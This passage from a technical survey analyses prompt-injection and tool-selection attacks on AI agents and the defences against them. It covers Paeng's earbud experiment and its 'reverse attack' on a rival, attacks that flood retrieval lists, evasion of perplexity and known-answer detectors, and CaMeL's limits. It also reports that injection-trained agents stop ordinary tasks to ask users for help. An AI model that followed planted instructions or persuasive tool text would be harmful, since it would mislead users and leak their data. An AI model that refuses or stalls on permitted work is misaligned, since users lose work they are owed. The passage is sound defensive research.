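One study, Paeng's *The Injection Paradox* (2026), does compare orders and persuasion directly in a choice among products. Paeng gave models 40 Korean documents, mostly blog reviews, about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for the two best products. The target product was a lesser-known pair of Edifier earbuds that appeared in four of the documents. Without the documents, two of the models never recommended it in 100 trials each, so any recommendation depended on the documents.

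Paeng altered one of the four Edifier documents, a blog review. The persuasive version added an emotional story, claims to be the latest for 2026, and a self-declared expert's baseless first-place ranking, but no orders. Another version kept the original text and inserted, in three places, the same order to recommend the product, which made the review about 10% longer. A combined version used both methods and tripled the review's length. The table shows how often the product was among the top two, in 100 trials per cell for the first two models and 50 for the others.

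| Model | Original review | Persuasion | Order | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

On Sonnet, persuasion nearly tripled the recommendation rate, while the order cut it by more than two thirds. A model can therefore react strongly against an order and still be easy to persuade, as we would expect if hierarchy training can't help. On Opus, persuasion raised the rate from 54% to 66%. This increase is not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that Opus resists persuasion. Paeng ran 50 trials per condition, and it would take about 260 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

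The order reduced recommendations of the product. A model that ignored it, as Wallace and colleagues train models to do, would have recommended the product as often as with the original review. Paeng also replaced the altered review with one of a brand outside the comparison, which left three Edifier documents. Opus then recommended the product in 28% of trials and Sonnet in 8%. With the combined version present, Opus's rate was 0%, so the product did worse with the manipulated review than with no such review. Opus's rate was also well below 28% with the order alone.

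The evidence for a penalty on the whole brand is much weaker for Sonnet. Its rate with the order alone was 8%, the same as with the review missing, so Sonnet may have discounted only that document. The rate fell to 2% with the combined version, a difference of three trials in 50.

A shopper would have noticed nothing, because no Claude model openly refused to recommend the product, and in the combined condition Opus filled its two places with better-known brands such as Apple, Samsung and Sony. The suspicion was also limited to the brand whose review contained the manipulation. When Paeng put the manipulation into a review of Apple's earbuds, Edifier's rates did not change significantly on any of the three Claude models.

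Results for other brands were less consistent. The combined manipulation lowered the recommendation rate for Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42% on Opus and from 76% to 62% on Sonnet. The drop on Sonnet could be chance, as could the changes for Samsung's earbuds on both models. On Haiku, the manipulation raised the recommendation rate for all three brands.

### Turning the reaction against a rival

If openly ordering a model to recommend a product makes the model recommend it less, a dishonest seller can plant such an order in a document about a competitor's product. Paeng calls this a reverse attack. The altered document was a blog review, so the seller might be able to publish a review of their own without access to anything the competitor controls. Paeng altered an existing review and put all 40 documents directly into the context, so it remains untested whether a new review would be retrieved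 and have the same effect.

The seller would also need to know which model the shopper uses. On GPT-4o-mini, the order raised the product's rate from 17% to 40%, so the same review would help the competitor there. The rate also rose on three newer OpenAI models when Paeng combined the order with a longer review, for example from 24% to 82% on GPT-5.4.

This attack doesn't fit easily into the earlier tests. Like a prompt injection, it fails if the planted instruction is removed, but the model never obeys the instruction. The harm occurs because the model correctly suspects the text but wrongly guesses who wrote it. A better detector of planted instructions could make the problem worse if the agent treats each detection as evidence against the product. The safer response is to discard the suspicious text and judge the product on the remaining documents.

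Warning the models to ignore injected instructions didn't restore normal behaviour. With Paeng's warning, Opus selected the product 20% of the time under the injected order and Sonnet 6%, compared with 54% and 26% originally. Listing criteria for the choice (noise cancelling, battery life, audio formats, water resistance and price) without any warning worked better, with rates of 36% and 22%. These criteria might also reduce the effect of empty praise, but Paeng did not test them against the persuasive review.

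### What Paeng measured and what training may explain

Paeng measured differences between models and attributes them to safety training. In Paeng's explanation, Claude models learn from a written set of principles to treat planted instructions as violations, and then trust the whole brand less, while OpenAI's models, which learned from human feedback, did not pick up this reaction.

The experiment can't establish that cause, because Claude and GPT models differ in data, size and design as well as safety training, and Paeng had no version of any model without the training. Haiku belongs to the same family as Sonnet and Opus but did not show the drop. Paeng acknowledges that size and training can't be separated within the Claude family, and that a simple reaction to certain keywords would produce the same results.

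OpenAI reportedly used instruction-hierarchy training on GPT-4o-mini, but the model's resistance to attacks has varied between experiments. When Chen and colleagues tested it for comparison with SecAlign, a standard injection in a tool's output succeeded only 1% of the time. In Paeng's experiment, the model followed a blunt order often enough to more than double a product's recommendations. The order to recommend earbuds was compatible with a request for earbuds, whereas the injection told the model to abandon its task. The two experiments may also have put the text in different message roles. Either difference could explain the result, and both matter for tool selection.

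### Whether the training could generalise into suspicion

Hierarchy training still plausibly helps more than its examples suggest. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of training, yet their model's resistance to them improved by more than 30%. Guo and colleagues trained a model on simple tasks about passwords, forbidden words and output formats, and it also became better at resisting injections in agent tasks. Both models learned something broader than their examples. They may have learned that text from strangers is often manipulative, which could also lead them to discount a tool's claim to be the best in the world.

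The drop on Opus suggests that such suspicion can affect a choice, since Opus seems to have counted the order against the product rather than just ignoring it. Sonnet also reacted against orders, but it accepted a self-declared expert's ranking when no order came with it. Its suspicion seems to need an obvious sign of manipulation, which a competent seller will leave out.

Dhouib and colleagues provide direct evidence that training against injection also changes how models behave when nobody is attacking them. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to complete the task without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and finishes, but the trained model stops and asks the user for the code. They saw similar failures in two model families and with two kinds of training, including a later version of SecAlign. The training penalizes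 models for following bad directions in tool output and gives them little practice in following good ones, so they become reluctant to act on either.

This is generalisation, but it doesn't help much with selection attacks. As Dhouib and colleagues describe it, the trained models still use tool output as information but avoid acting on its guidance. A false promise of refundable fares is information, so the models can still use it. The training could therefore make an agent less useful without making it any harder to persuade. On AgentDojo, the later version of SecAlign lowered the share of ordinary tasks that one model completed by seven percentage points.

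The method that Dhouib and colleagues propose could be adapted to selection more easily than SecAlign. They run a frozen copy of the model on clean text and record the probability it gives to each possible next token. They then train the model to reproduce those probabilities when the text contains an injection. For each token i, training minimises

D_KL(q_i ‖ p_θ(·|h̃_i))

where q_i is the frozen copy's distribution on the clean text, p_θ(·|h̃_i) is the trained model's distribution on the text with the injection, and D_KL measures how far apart the two are. The same objective also applies to clean text, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour. On one model, injections in AgentDojo fell from 39.5% success to 1.0%, at a cost of one percentage point in completed tasks.

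The added text in this formula doesn't have to be an order. A developer could add praise to a tool description and train the model to make the same choice it would have made from the plain version. Such training might reduce the advantage of superlatives and claims of popularity. It couldn't remove the advantage of a specific lie, such as a false promise of refundable fares, because the model should respond to that promise when it is true. It would also preserve any preferences the frozen copy already had among the plain descriptions.

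A generally suspicious model would have other problems. Honest publishers also describe their tools favourably, and some of their claims are correct. A model that penalised every strong claim would favour vague descriptions over accurate ones, and attackers would soon learn to make weaker claims.

### An experiment that would decide the question

The missing comparison would test one model before and after hierarchy training against two attacks with the same goal. In the flight example, both attacks aim to steal the traveller's passport number. In the injection attack, the agent books through an honest tool but reads a page containing an instruction to send the number elsewhere. In the selection attack, the agent chooses between the thief's tool and four honest ones, and the description of the thief's tool contains attractive claims but no instruction.

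Let θ_0 be the model before training and θ_1 the same model afterwards. A(θ) is the share of trials in which the model obeys the planted order. S(θ) is the thief's selection rate with the attractive description, and S_0(θ) is the rate for the same tool with a plain one. The training's benefit against each attack is then

G_injection = A(θ_0) − A(θ_1)

G_selection = [S(θ_0) − S_0(θ_0)] − [S(θ_1) − S_0(θ_1)]

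The second formula subtracts the plain description's rate because training may change which tools a model prefers even without an attack. If hierarchy training doesn't help against selection attacks, G_injection should be large and G_selection close to zero. If the training creates a broader suspicion, both should be positive. A result like Paeng's on Opus would put S(θ_1) below S_0(θ_1).

Two additions would settle most of the doubts about the earlier studies. One is another version of the thief's description that orders the model to pick the tool, which would test whether the training stops orders aimed only at selection. The other is to present every description both in the system message and in a lower-ranked role, which would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of its position. Including honest tools with true but equally attractive descriptions would show how much any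 added suspicion reduces the selection of honest tools. The experiment would need about 800 requests per condition to detect a G_selection of ten percentage points reliably if the rates are near 50%.

Nobody appears to have compared models with and without instruction-hierarchy training on matched injection and selection attacks. Shi and colleagues came closest by comparing models with and without the training, but they had no matching injection attack, and their tool descriptions may have contained orders. Paeng compared orders with persuasion but did not test a model from before the training. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini before and after the training, but not against selection attacks. *Meta-SecAlign* reports results for newer open models, but only on injection and general ability. Guo and colleagues have released their training tasks, so an outside group could train an open model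 on them and run both attacks.

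## Filters and system designs built to stop injected instructions

Developers who don't want to rely on a model's training can scan text before the model reads it, or restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Most of these defences check for an instruction in the wrong place or an action that the user didn't request, but a selection attack may contain neither.

### Detectors

*Known-answer detection* gives a language model a trivial task with a known answer, followed by the suspect text. In the version that Shi and colleagues tested, the model has to repeat the phrase "Hello World!" and ignore everything after it. If the reply lacks the phrase, the detector flags the text, on the assumption that an instruction in it diverted the model from the task.

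*Perplexity detection* measures how predictable the wording is. If a language model gives the i-th of n tokens the probability p_i, based on the tokens before it, then

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i)

Strings of odd tokens have higher perplexity than fluent text. Shi and colleagues used 100 benign tool documents to set a perplexity threshold that only about 1% of benign documents should exceed. A windowed version scores each stretch of five or ten tokens separately, so a long ordinary description doesn't mask a short odd passage.

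They tested 28 ToolHijacker documents, seven for each version of the attack in each catalogue.

| Detector | Caught, language-model search | Caught, gradients | Honest tools flagged, MetaTool | Honest tools flagged, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Perplexity | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1.01% | 0.85% |
| Windowed perplexity | 1 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 0% | 2.99% |

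The sample is small, but a detector that caught one malicious document in ten would miss all 28 only about 5% of the time. Windowed perplexity did best, but on ToolBench it caught two malicious documents and flagged about 290 benign ones.

Shi and colleagues explain that their documents read as ordinary descriptions of a tool for the task. The language-model version is fluent throughout, while the gradient version sometimes contains a clumsy passage that the windowed detector can find. Known-answer detection relies on the injected text pulling the model away from its task, which a description of a weather service doesn't do. Even an order to pick the tool might not, because the detection test only asks the model to repeat a phrase and gives it no tool to pick. This could explain why known-answer detection missed everything, while the language-model detector used by Dai and colleagues, which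 examined the wording itself, caught most of ToolHijacker's descriptions. That detector caught none of TSA's. Meta's injection classifier, Llama Prompt Guard, did not help against ToolFlood.

*MindGuard* uses the model's attention weights to detect poisoned tool calls. These weights are a rough guide to which parts of the input influenced a call. In a normal call, they concentrate on the user's request and the document of the tool the agent is calling. If another tool's document also has a strong influence, MindGuard flags the call and identifies that tool as the source. This works well against tool shadowing. MindGuard's average precision on poisoned calls was 94% to 99%.

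In a selection attack, however, the influential document belongs to the tool that the agent calls, so the pattern looks normal. *MindGuard* excludes calls to the attacker's own tool on the grounds that ordinary permission systems should catch them, but there is no obvious reason why a permission system would stop a flight tool from booking a flight.

### Scanners for skills

Scanners check a skill's instructions and scripts for harmful behaviour, usually before anyone installs it. Four studies from 2026 measured commercial and research scanners on labelled skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) used 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, while *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested on skills from sources kept out of training. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) compared systems on 78 skills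 that human reviewers had checked.

| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | *MalSkillBench* | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | *MalSkillBench* | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Snyk | *MalSkillBench* | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | *MalSkillBench* | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Cisco, by number of alerts | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
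| Cisco, with a language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco, local mode | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | *MaliciousSkillBench* | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco | *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 15% | 0% |

Cisco's scanner caught between 2.5% and 93% of malicious skills, depending on its settings and the test, so a report that a skill passed the scanner means little without the settings.

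False alarms matter more in a real catalogue than in these tests, because most real skills are harmless. If 1% of 10,000 skills were malicious, then at the rates in the table Sentry would catch 98 of those 100 and flag about 2,300 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 25 would be correct. A marketplace could have people review that many skills once, but an agent that had to stop at every flag would be of little use.

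*SkillGate* (2026) attributes many false alarms to pattern matching, because harmless skills often contain security-related words. The scanner ClawVet flagged 756 of 1,500 harmless skills, and SkillScanner flagged 261. Scanners that react only to explicit signs of malware avoid this problem but miss most attacks. *MalSkillBench* explains that the harmful step often looks like a plausible prerequisite, such as installing a component.

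Having a language model look more closely at suspicious skills can reduce false alarms. *SkillSieve* (2026) starts with a lightweight check that caught all 55 malicious skills in its test but also flagged about a third of the 335 harmless ones. Later stages, including a jury of models, cut the false alarms to five. However, *SkillSieve* set the first check's threshold just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in the same test, so the perfect catch rate partly reflects that choice. *MaliciousSkillBench* found no method that combined a high catch rate with few false alarms on skills from new sources.

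Scanners can help against poisoned selection when the files themselves are harmful, since a password stealer is malware however the agent came to choose it. The look-alike skills reported in November show how an attacker can hide such malware. According to ThreatRoundup, they contained the genuine, correctly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loaded the attacker's code from the same folder. IT之家 adds that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the GitHub review of AIR's test skill and attributes the scanners' failure there to the time gap between review and use.

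A scanner has even less to examine in the thief's flight tool. The tool's code runs on the thief's server, and the public part is a polite, accurate description with a parameter for the passport number, which the four legitimate tools also have.

### Fixed rules outside the model

An attacker who can query a detector can learn to get past it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an attacking model tried to extract three secrets from another model's system prompt, revising its messages after each round of ten attempts. A filter on the incoming text that combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier failed at round 39. A system prompt that ranked the developer's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the system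 prompt had no leaks in 15,000 attempts, either alone or combined with the other defences.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase from the system prompt word for word, which is almost exactly what the program blocked. A reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the program without counting as a leak. Most of the researchers also work for a company that sells AI security testing. Still, no wording can change such a program's rule, which is a real advantage over a model.

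A rule that blocked the traveller's passport number in every outgoing message would stop the theft through the planted page, but it would also stop every legitimate booking. A useful rule has to depend on where the number is going and why.

### How CaMeL works

Several designs separate deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. In the simplest, *plan-then-execute*, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything from outside and then sticks to the list. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, which plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, but it can change what the email says. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends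 the pattern only in combination with other controls.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind found in this design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its original plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

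Their own system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. It works in five steps.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool documents, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. This model returns a value of a set type, such as an email address or a yes or no.
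4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people or services allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags of the arguments against a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Values inherit tags from the values they came from. If the program computes v from v_1 to v_n, a standard rule is

sources(v) = sources(v_1) ∪ … ∪ sources(v_n)

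readers(v) = readers(v_1) ∩ … ∩ readers(v_n)

Each value then has the trust level of its least trusted source and the privacy level of its most private source. *CaMeLoT* (2026) states that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable, and that the tags control where that value can go. In Willison's example, Bob's address comes from an email, so the policy requires the user's approval before sending the message unless the user already trusts that address.

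FIDES, a related system, labels content by how far the agent can trust it and how confidential it is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one action at a time and hides the tools' outputs from the planner. This makes the agent more flexible, but the labels still record only source and confidentiality. A false promise of refundable fares and a true one from the same publisher would get the same labels.

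### The flight booking under CaMeL

Suppose the privileged model writes a program that looks up the refund rules, has the quarantined model classify the fare as refundable or not, and books the flight through an honest tool. The refund page contains an order to send the passport number to an outside address. Only the quarantined model reads the page, and it can't send anything. The worst it can do is answer "refundable" when the fare isn't. If the interpreter works as intended, P(harm | obeyed) for theft of the passport number falls to zero in the injection chain.

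Suppose the thief's tool is in the catalogue and has the most attractive description. The privileged model has to read tool documents to write the program, so the thief's text reaches the model that CaMeL otherwise protects. If the model picks the thief's tool, the program itself sends the passport number there. The number came from the user and is going to a flight-booking service, as the user asked. A policy blocks the call only if it lists the services that may receive passport numbers, and someone has to decide which services belong on that list.

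CaMeL leaves both tool shadowing and poisoned selection possible because it treats tool descriptions as trusted. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define an agent's control flow as secure if it follows a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, "such as tool or environment descriptions". *MindGuard* criticises CaMeL on this point, because an instruction in a tool description can poison the plan before the program exists.

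Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, offers a formal way to see the difference. He compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. Let s and s′ be two possible values of the user's private data. The agent is *relatively secure* if, for every such pair,

the attacker can tell s from s′ through an injection ⇒ the attacker can tell s from s′ through the reference agent

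Dongol counts an injection as a leak only if it reveals more than the plan already would. If the plan sends the passport number to the thief, the reference agent reveals it too, so this does not count as a leak. His claims exclude poisoned tool descriptions, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as the thief's booking service.

Untrusted text can also influence the choice after the plan is complete. A program might compare offers from several services and book whichever the quarantined model rates best. Or it might book with one airline if the refund page promises refunds and with another if it doesn't. The text then determines which part of the program runs, although the user's request justified both parts. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on such a decision *branch steering*. In their example, a web-browsing agent's plan includes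 a step for closing cookie notices. An advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it, which takes it to the attacker's site.

Tags might expose some of these cases, but according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues criticize CaMeL's interpreter for missing some of this influence. A value can keep a trusted label even though an untrusted condition decided which value the program used. A stricter interpreter would mark the airline as chosen under outside influence. But every legitimate fare comparison would get the same mark, so a rule against marked choices would either block the booking or require the user's approval every time.

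### What the designers leave open

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved". In the passage that Willison quotes, the researchers say that users have to write and maintain the security policies, and that frequent approval requests can wear them down. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of the ten CaMeL researchers, make a related point about choices, using the example of a hypothetical assistant that recommends products from customer reviews. In the design they suggest, a separate model reads each review alone and reduces it to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". An instruction injected into a toaster review then can't affect any other toaster. It can still get that toaster full marks, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the seller could achieve the same by writing a good review.

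An injection defence can reasonably stop here, since the attacker is left no better off than an ordinary liar. But a selection attack consists entirely of lying well, so this design doesn't prevent it. The design also wouldn't stop the reverse attack on Edifier's earbuds if the seller planted the instruction in a review of the competitor's product, because that review counts towards the competitor's rating.

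An attacker can also target the answer the user reads. *CapLite* (2026) describes a travel task in which the only instruction injected into a review is to include a certain sentence in the final answer. The proposed defence allowed no forbidden action, but the injection still affected the answer. If the sentence recommends a bad hotel, the user may choose it without any further action by the agent.

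### Security and usefulness in recent tests

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5, in a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents. Across 949 injected tasks per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. On GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The researchers used no policies on where data could go, so the reduction came only from separating planning from reading.

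In all the attacks that still succeeded, one agent had put text from a tool into its request to another agent, which then treated that text as a user's instruction. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that does not reach the second agent's planner, and it stopped every attack.

GPT-5.5 resisted all of the attacks without CaMeL, so the test shows no benefit for that model. But the attacks were fixed, and the adaptive attacker of Kurakin and colleagues eventually beat even Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how cleverly an attack is worded, so it should help more against an adaptive attacker than this test suggests.

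The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest models. Many failures occurred because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only from a tool's output, and its program didn't include that step. In other cases, a tool returned data for a slightly different period or machine than requested, and the program continued anyway. Similarly, a flight-booking program could book a Saturday flight because the Friday flight was full and the search tool returned the Saturday one instead.

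Small models have more trouble with defenses like CaMeL. In one example from *CapLite*, CaMeL called a 1.7-billion-parameter model 30 times and never used a tool. In another, with an 8-billion-parameter model, an undefended agent sent money to the attacker. CaMeL prevented the theft but returned an empty answer.

Planning ahead is also harder when the agent works by looking at a screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans for such tasks averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches in AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Policies on data are also hard to apply, because what a click at a given position does depends on what is on the screen.

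### Limits on the damage

Some protections work however the attacker got in. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access it needs for the task. Dongol proved that a strong version of this makes an agent relatively secure whatever its plan. In that version, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. An agent that reads an email before losing its tools can be attacked in between. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model's decision to obey doesn't depend on the secrets, and it covers only attackers who see the messages but not their timing.

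This would protect the traveller from the refund page if the agent lost its email tool before reading the page. But the agent has to keep a booking tool to book. It can still limit what each tool receives. If it compares fares without sending any personal details, four of the five services never receive the passport number. The service it chooses still does, and the thief wants the agent to choose the thief's tool.

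A *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running programs, limits harm from code that runs on the user's side. A skill that installs a password stealer can do little if its scripts have no access to passwords or the network. The flight tool can still collect the passport number without such access, because the agent sends the number to a server outside the sandbox.

User confirmation can catch attacks of either kind, but only if the request shows what the user needs to spot the attack. Dongol describes an agent that asks Alice to approve an email reply. If her approval covers the email tool in general, an injected instruction can use it to send her private data before the real reply goes out. Limiting her approval to the exact message prevents this, unless the private data happens to be identical to the reply. The table applies this to the flight example.

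| What has happened | What the user sees | Whether it looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A web page ordered the agent to email the passport number | An email to a stranger containing the number | Yes |
| A tool description changed the recipient of a requested email | A familiar email tool | Only if the request shows the address |
| The thief's tool won the booking | A flight on Friday, a fair price and the usual passenger details | Only if the user checks who runs the service |
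| A false claim made a fare look refundable | A refundable flight to Lisbon | No |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. A traveller who has just asked for a flight is especially likely to do so, because the request matches what they expected. The approval dialog would reveal a bad selection only if it named the company behind the tool, showed that the company was new to the user, and listed the other services the agent passed over. Even then, a traveller who has never heard of any of the five services would have little reason to refuse.

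## Defences for the catalogue, the retriever and the choice

A traveller who doesn't know any of the five flight services needs to know who runs each one and whether its description is true. Detectors of injected instructions don't supply that information. A catalogue can check it before accepting a tool, a retriever can use it to decide which tools to list, and an agent can use it to choose among them.

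### Identity checks and review in the catalogue

An encrypted connection and a login don't establish that a service is trustworthy. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains that a certificate only shows that the agent's application has reached the address it asked for, and a thief can get a valid certificate for the thief's own site. MCP has no step at which the application decides whether to accept a server as a provider of tools, and no field for the kind of data the server may handle. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes adding both on top of the protocol. The application would then send data to a server only if

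clearance(server) ≥ sensitivity(data)

A service cleared only for dates and fares would never receive a passport number. These clearances would also provide the list of approved recipients that CaMeL's policies need, but someone would still have to investigate the thief's company before deciding whether to clear it.

The official MCP Registry checks much less. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* describes it as a preview. The table gives the registry's main rules. The package rules come from a copy of the requirements in Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), and the others come from the registry's own guidance and terms.

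| Subject | Current rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Must prove control of a GitHub account or web domain | One person can control many of them |
| Software package | Publisher must prove ownership, and the package must come from a permitted host | The registry leaves scanning of the code to others |
| Version | Publisher can't change a version's entry after publication, and must give each update a new version number | The server itself sends the tool descriptions, which can still change |
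| Text | Must not mislead or falsely imply another company's endorsement | Maintainers rely largely on others to find violations |

Community members can report a server, and the maintainers can then block it, as Model Context Protocol explained at the launch. Under the moderation policy, the maintainers remove a server if its description is full of marketing copy and its program does something unrelated, but they don't remove servers for bugs or security weaknesses. A working flight tool with a flattering description would probably stay listed.

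The registry expects marketplaces to vet servers further, but many apparently don't. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that OX Security examined 15,465 listed MCP servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some entries relied on expired domains. Where a domain serves as proof of identity, its next buyer might inherit the previous publisher's reputation.

### Signatures and fixed versions

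A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued a text and that nobody has altered it since. *MCP-38* (2026) lists signatures among the protections that MCP lacks, along with any built-in way for a client to notice that a tool has changed after approval. A client can add its own check by storing a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the approved text. If m_t is the approved tool document, m′_t the one the server sends now, and H the hash function, the client suspends the tool when

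H(m′_t) ≠ H(m_t)

and waits for a new review. This would have interrupted the attack in Microsoft's example, where an update added a hidden instruction to a tool for checking suppliers. It would also delay honest updates.

The hash covers only the description, so the operator of a remote server can change the program without changing the hash. Fixing the version of a program on the user's own computer may not be enough either. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which servers fixed to one version silently fetched new dependencies, the outside components a program relies on. To prevent this, the user has to fix the versions of those components too.

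Attackers can also take over an honest publisher's release process. Jawad and Brunel cite a May 2026 incident in which attackers hijacked the TanStack project's release system and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all with valid proof of origin.

None of these checks stops a publisher who was dishonest from the start. The thief can sign the flight tool, never change it, and collect passport numbers from the first booking. The signature then helps investigators find the publisher if the identity behind the key is real.

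### Six defences against a flooded list

The retriever can limit the damage from malicious tools already in the catalogue. Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against ToolFlood, their attack that fills the retrieved list with the attacker's tools. They planted 100 tools in the ToolBench catalogue, had the retriever return five, and had GPT-4o choose from them.

| Defence | Agent picked an attacker's tool | Attacker's tools filled the whole list |
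|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Llama Prompt Guard | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Keyword search added to embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Reranking for diversity | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Reputation-aware ranking | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard looks for injected instructions, and ToolFlood's descriptions contain none. The keyword search used BM25, a standard method that scores a document by the words it shares with a request. This search probably made little difference because the attacker writes the descriptions from sample requests, so the descriptions share many words with real requests.

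The duplicate filter removed any tool whose similarity to a higher-ranked tool exceeded 0.92, but most of ToolFlood's tools were varied enough to stay below that limit. Even when the filter let a legitimate tool onto the list, GPT-4o usually picked one of the attacker's tools.

Reranking for diversity builds the list one tool at a time from the 50 best matches. If L is the list so far, the next tool is the one with the highest value of

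λ s(q,t) − (1 − λ) max_{u∈L} s(t,u)

where λ was 0.5. The first term rewards similarity to the request, and the second penalises similarity to a tool already on the list. The first place still goes to the closest match, which usually belongs to the attacker. For one request about tracking learning progress, reranking reduced the attacker's tools from four to one, but that one stayed at the top. For another, about scheduling language lessons, the attacker still held four of the five places. The method favours variety, and an attacker can supply variety.

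Reputation-aware ranking used the score

0.7 s(q,t) + 0.3 rep(t)

with a reputation of 1 for honest tools and 0.3 for the attacker's. The attacker loses 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points, which a tool can make up by being 0.30 closer to the request in similarity. ToolBench often leaves room for this. Across the ten tasks, the average similarity between a request and the nearest honest tool was only 0.46 to 0.64. A planted tool with a similarity of 0.85 would outrank an honest one with 0.50, despite the worse reputation. Jawad and Brunel also set the reputations by hand, so the test assumes that the catalogue already distrusts the attacker.

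The publisher cap worked best. It left the attacker at most two of the five places, and the success rate of 41.4% is close to the 40% that an even draw from such a list would give. However, Jawad and Brunel published all the planted tools from a single account. If the cap is c tools per publisher, an attacker needs

⌈k/c⌉

accounts to fill a list of k places, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three accounts are enough for a list of five with a cap of two. Even a cap of one raises the number only to five, and GitHub accounts are free. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many.

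The cap therefore depends on identities that are costly to fake. A catalogue could require company records or a deposit from each publisher. Hijacking one trusted publisher would not be enough to fill the list, because the cap applies to that publisher too. But the cap does nothing against ToolHijacker or ToolTweak, which need only one tool. Jawad and Brunel didn't report results for combined defences or for attackers who adapted to the defences, so the figures may overstate how well the better defences work.

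### Rewriting descriptions

Another defence removes the sales language from tool descriptions before the agent chooses. Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model paraphrase every description, with instructions to be objective, drop opinions and keep the essential information. The table shows how often the agent then picked the attacker's tool from a set of five. In the "adapted" column, the attacker ran ToolTweak against an agent that already used the defence.

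| Model | ToolTweak | Paraphrased | Adapted | Fixed suffix | Fixed suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 68.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 89.5% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 61.3% | 32.7% |
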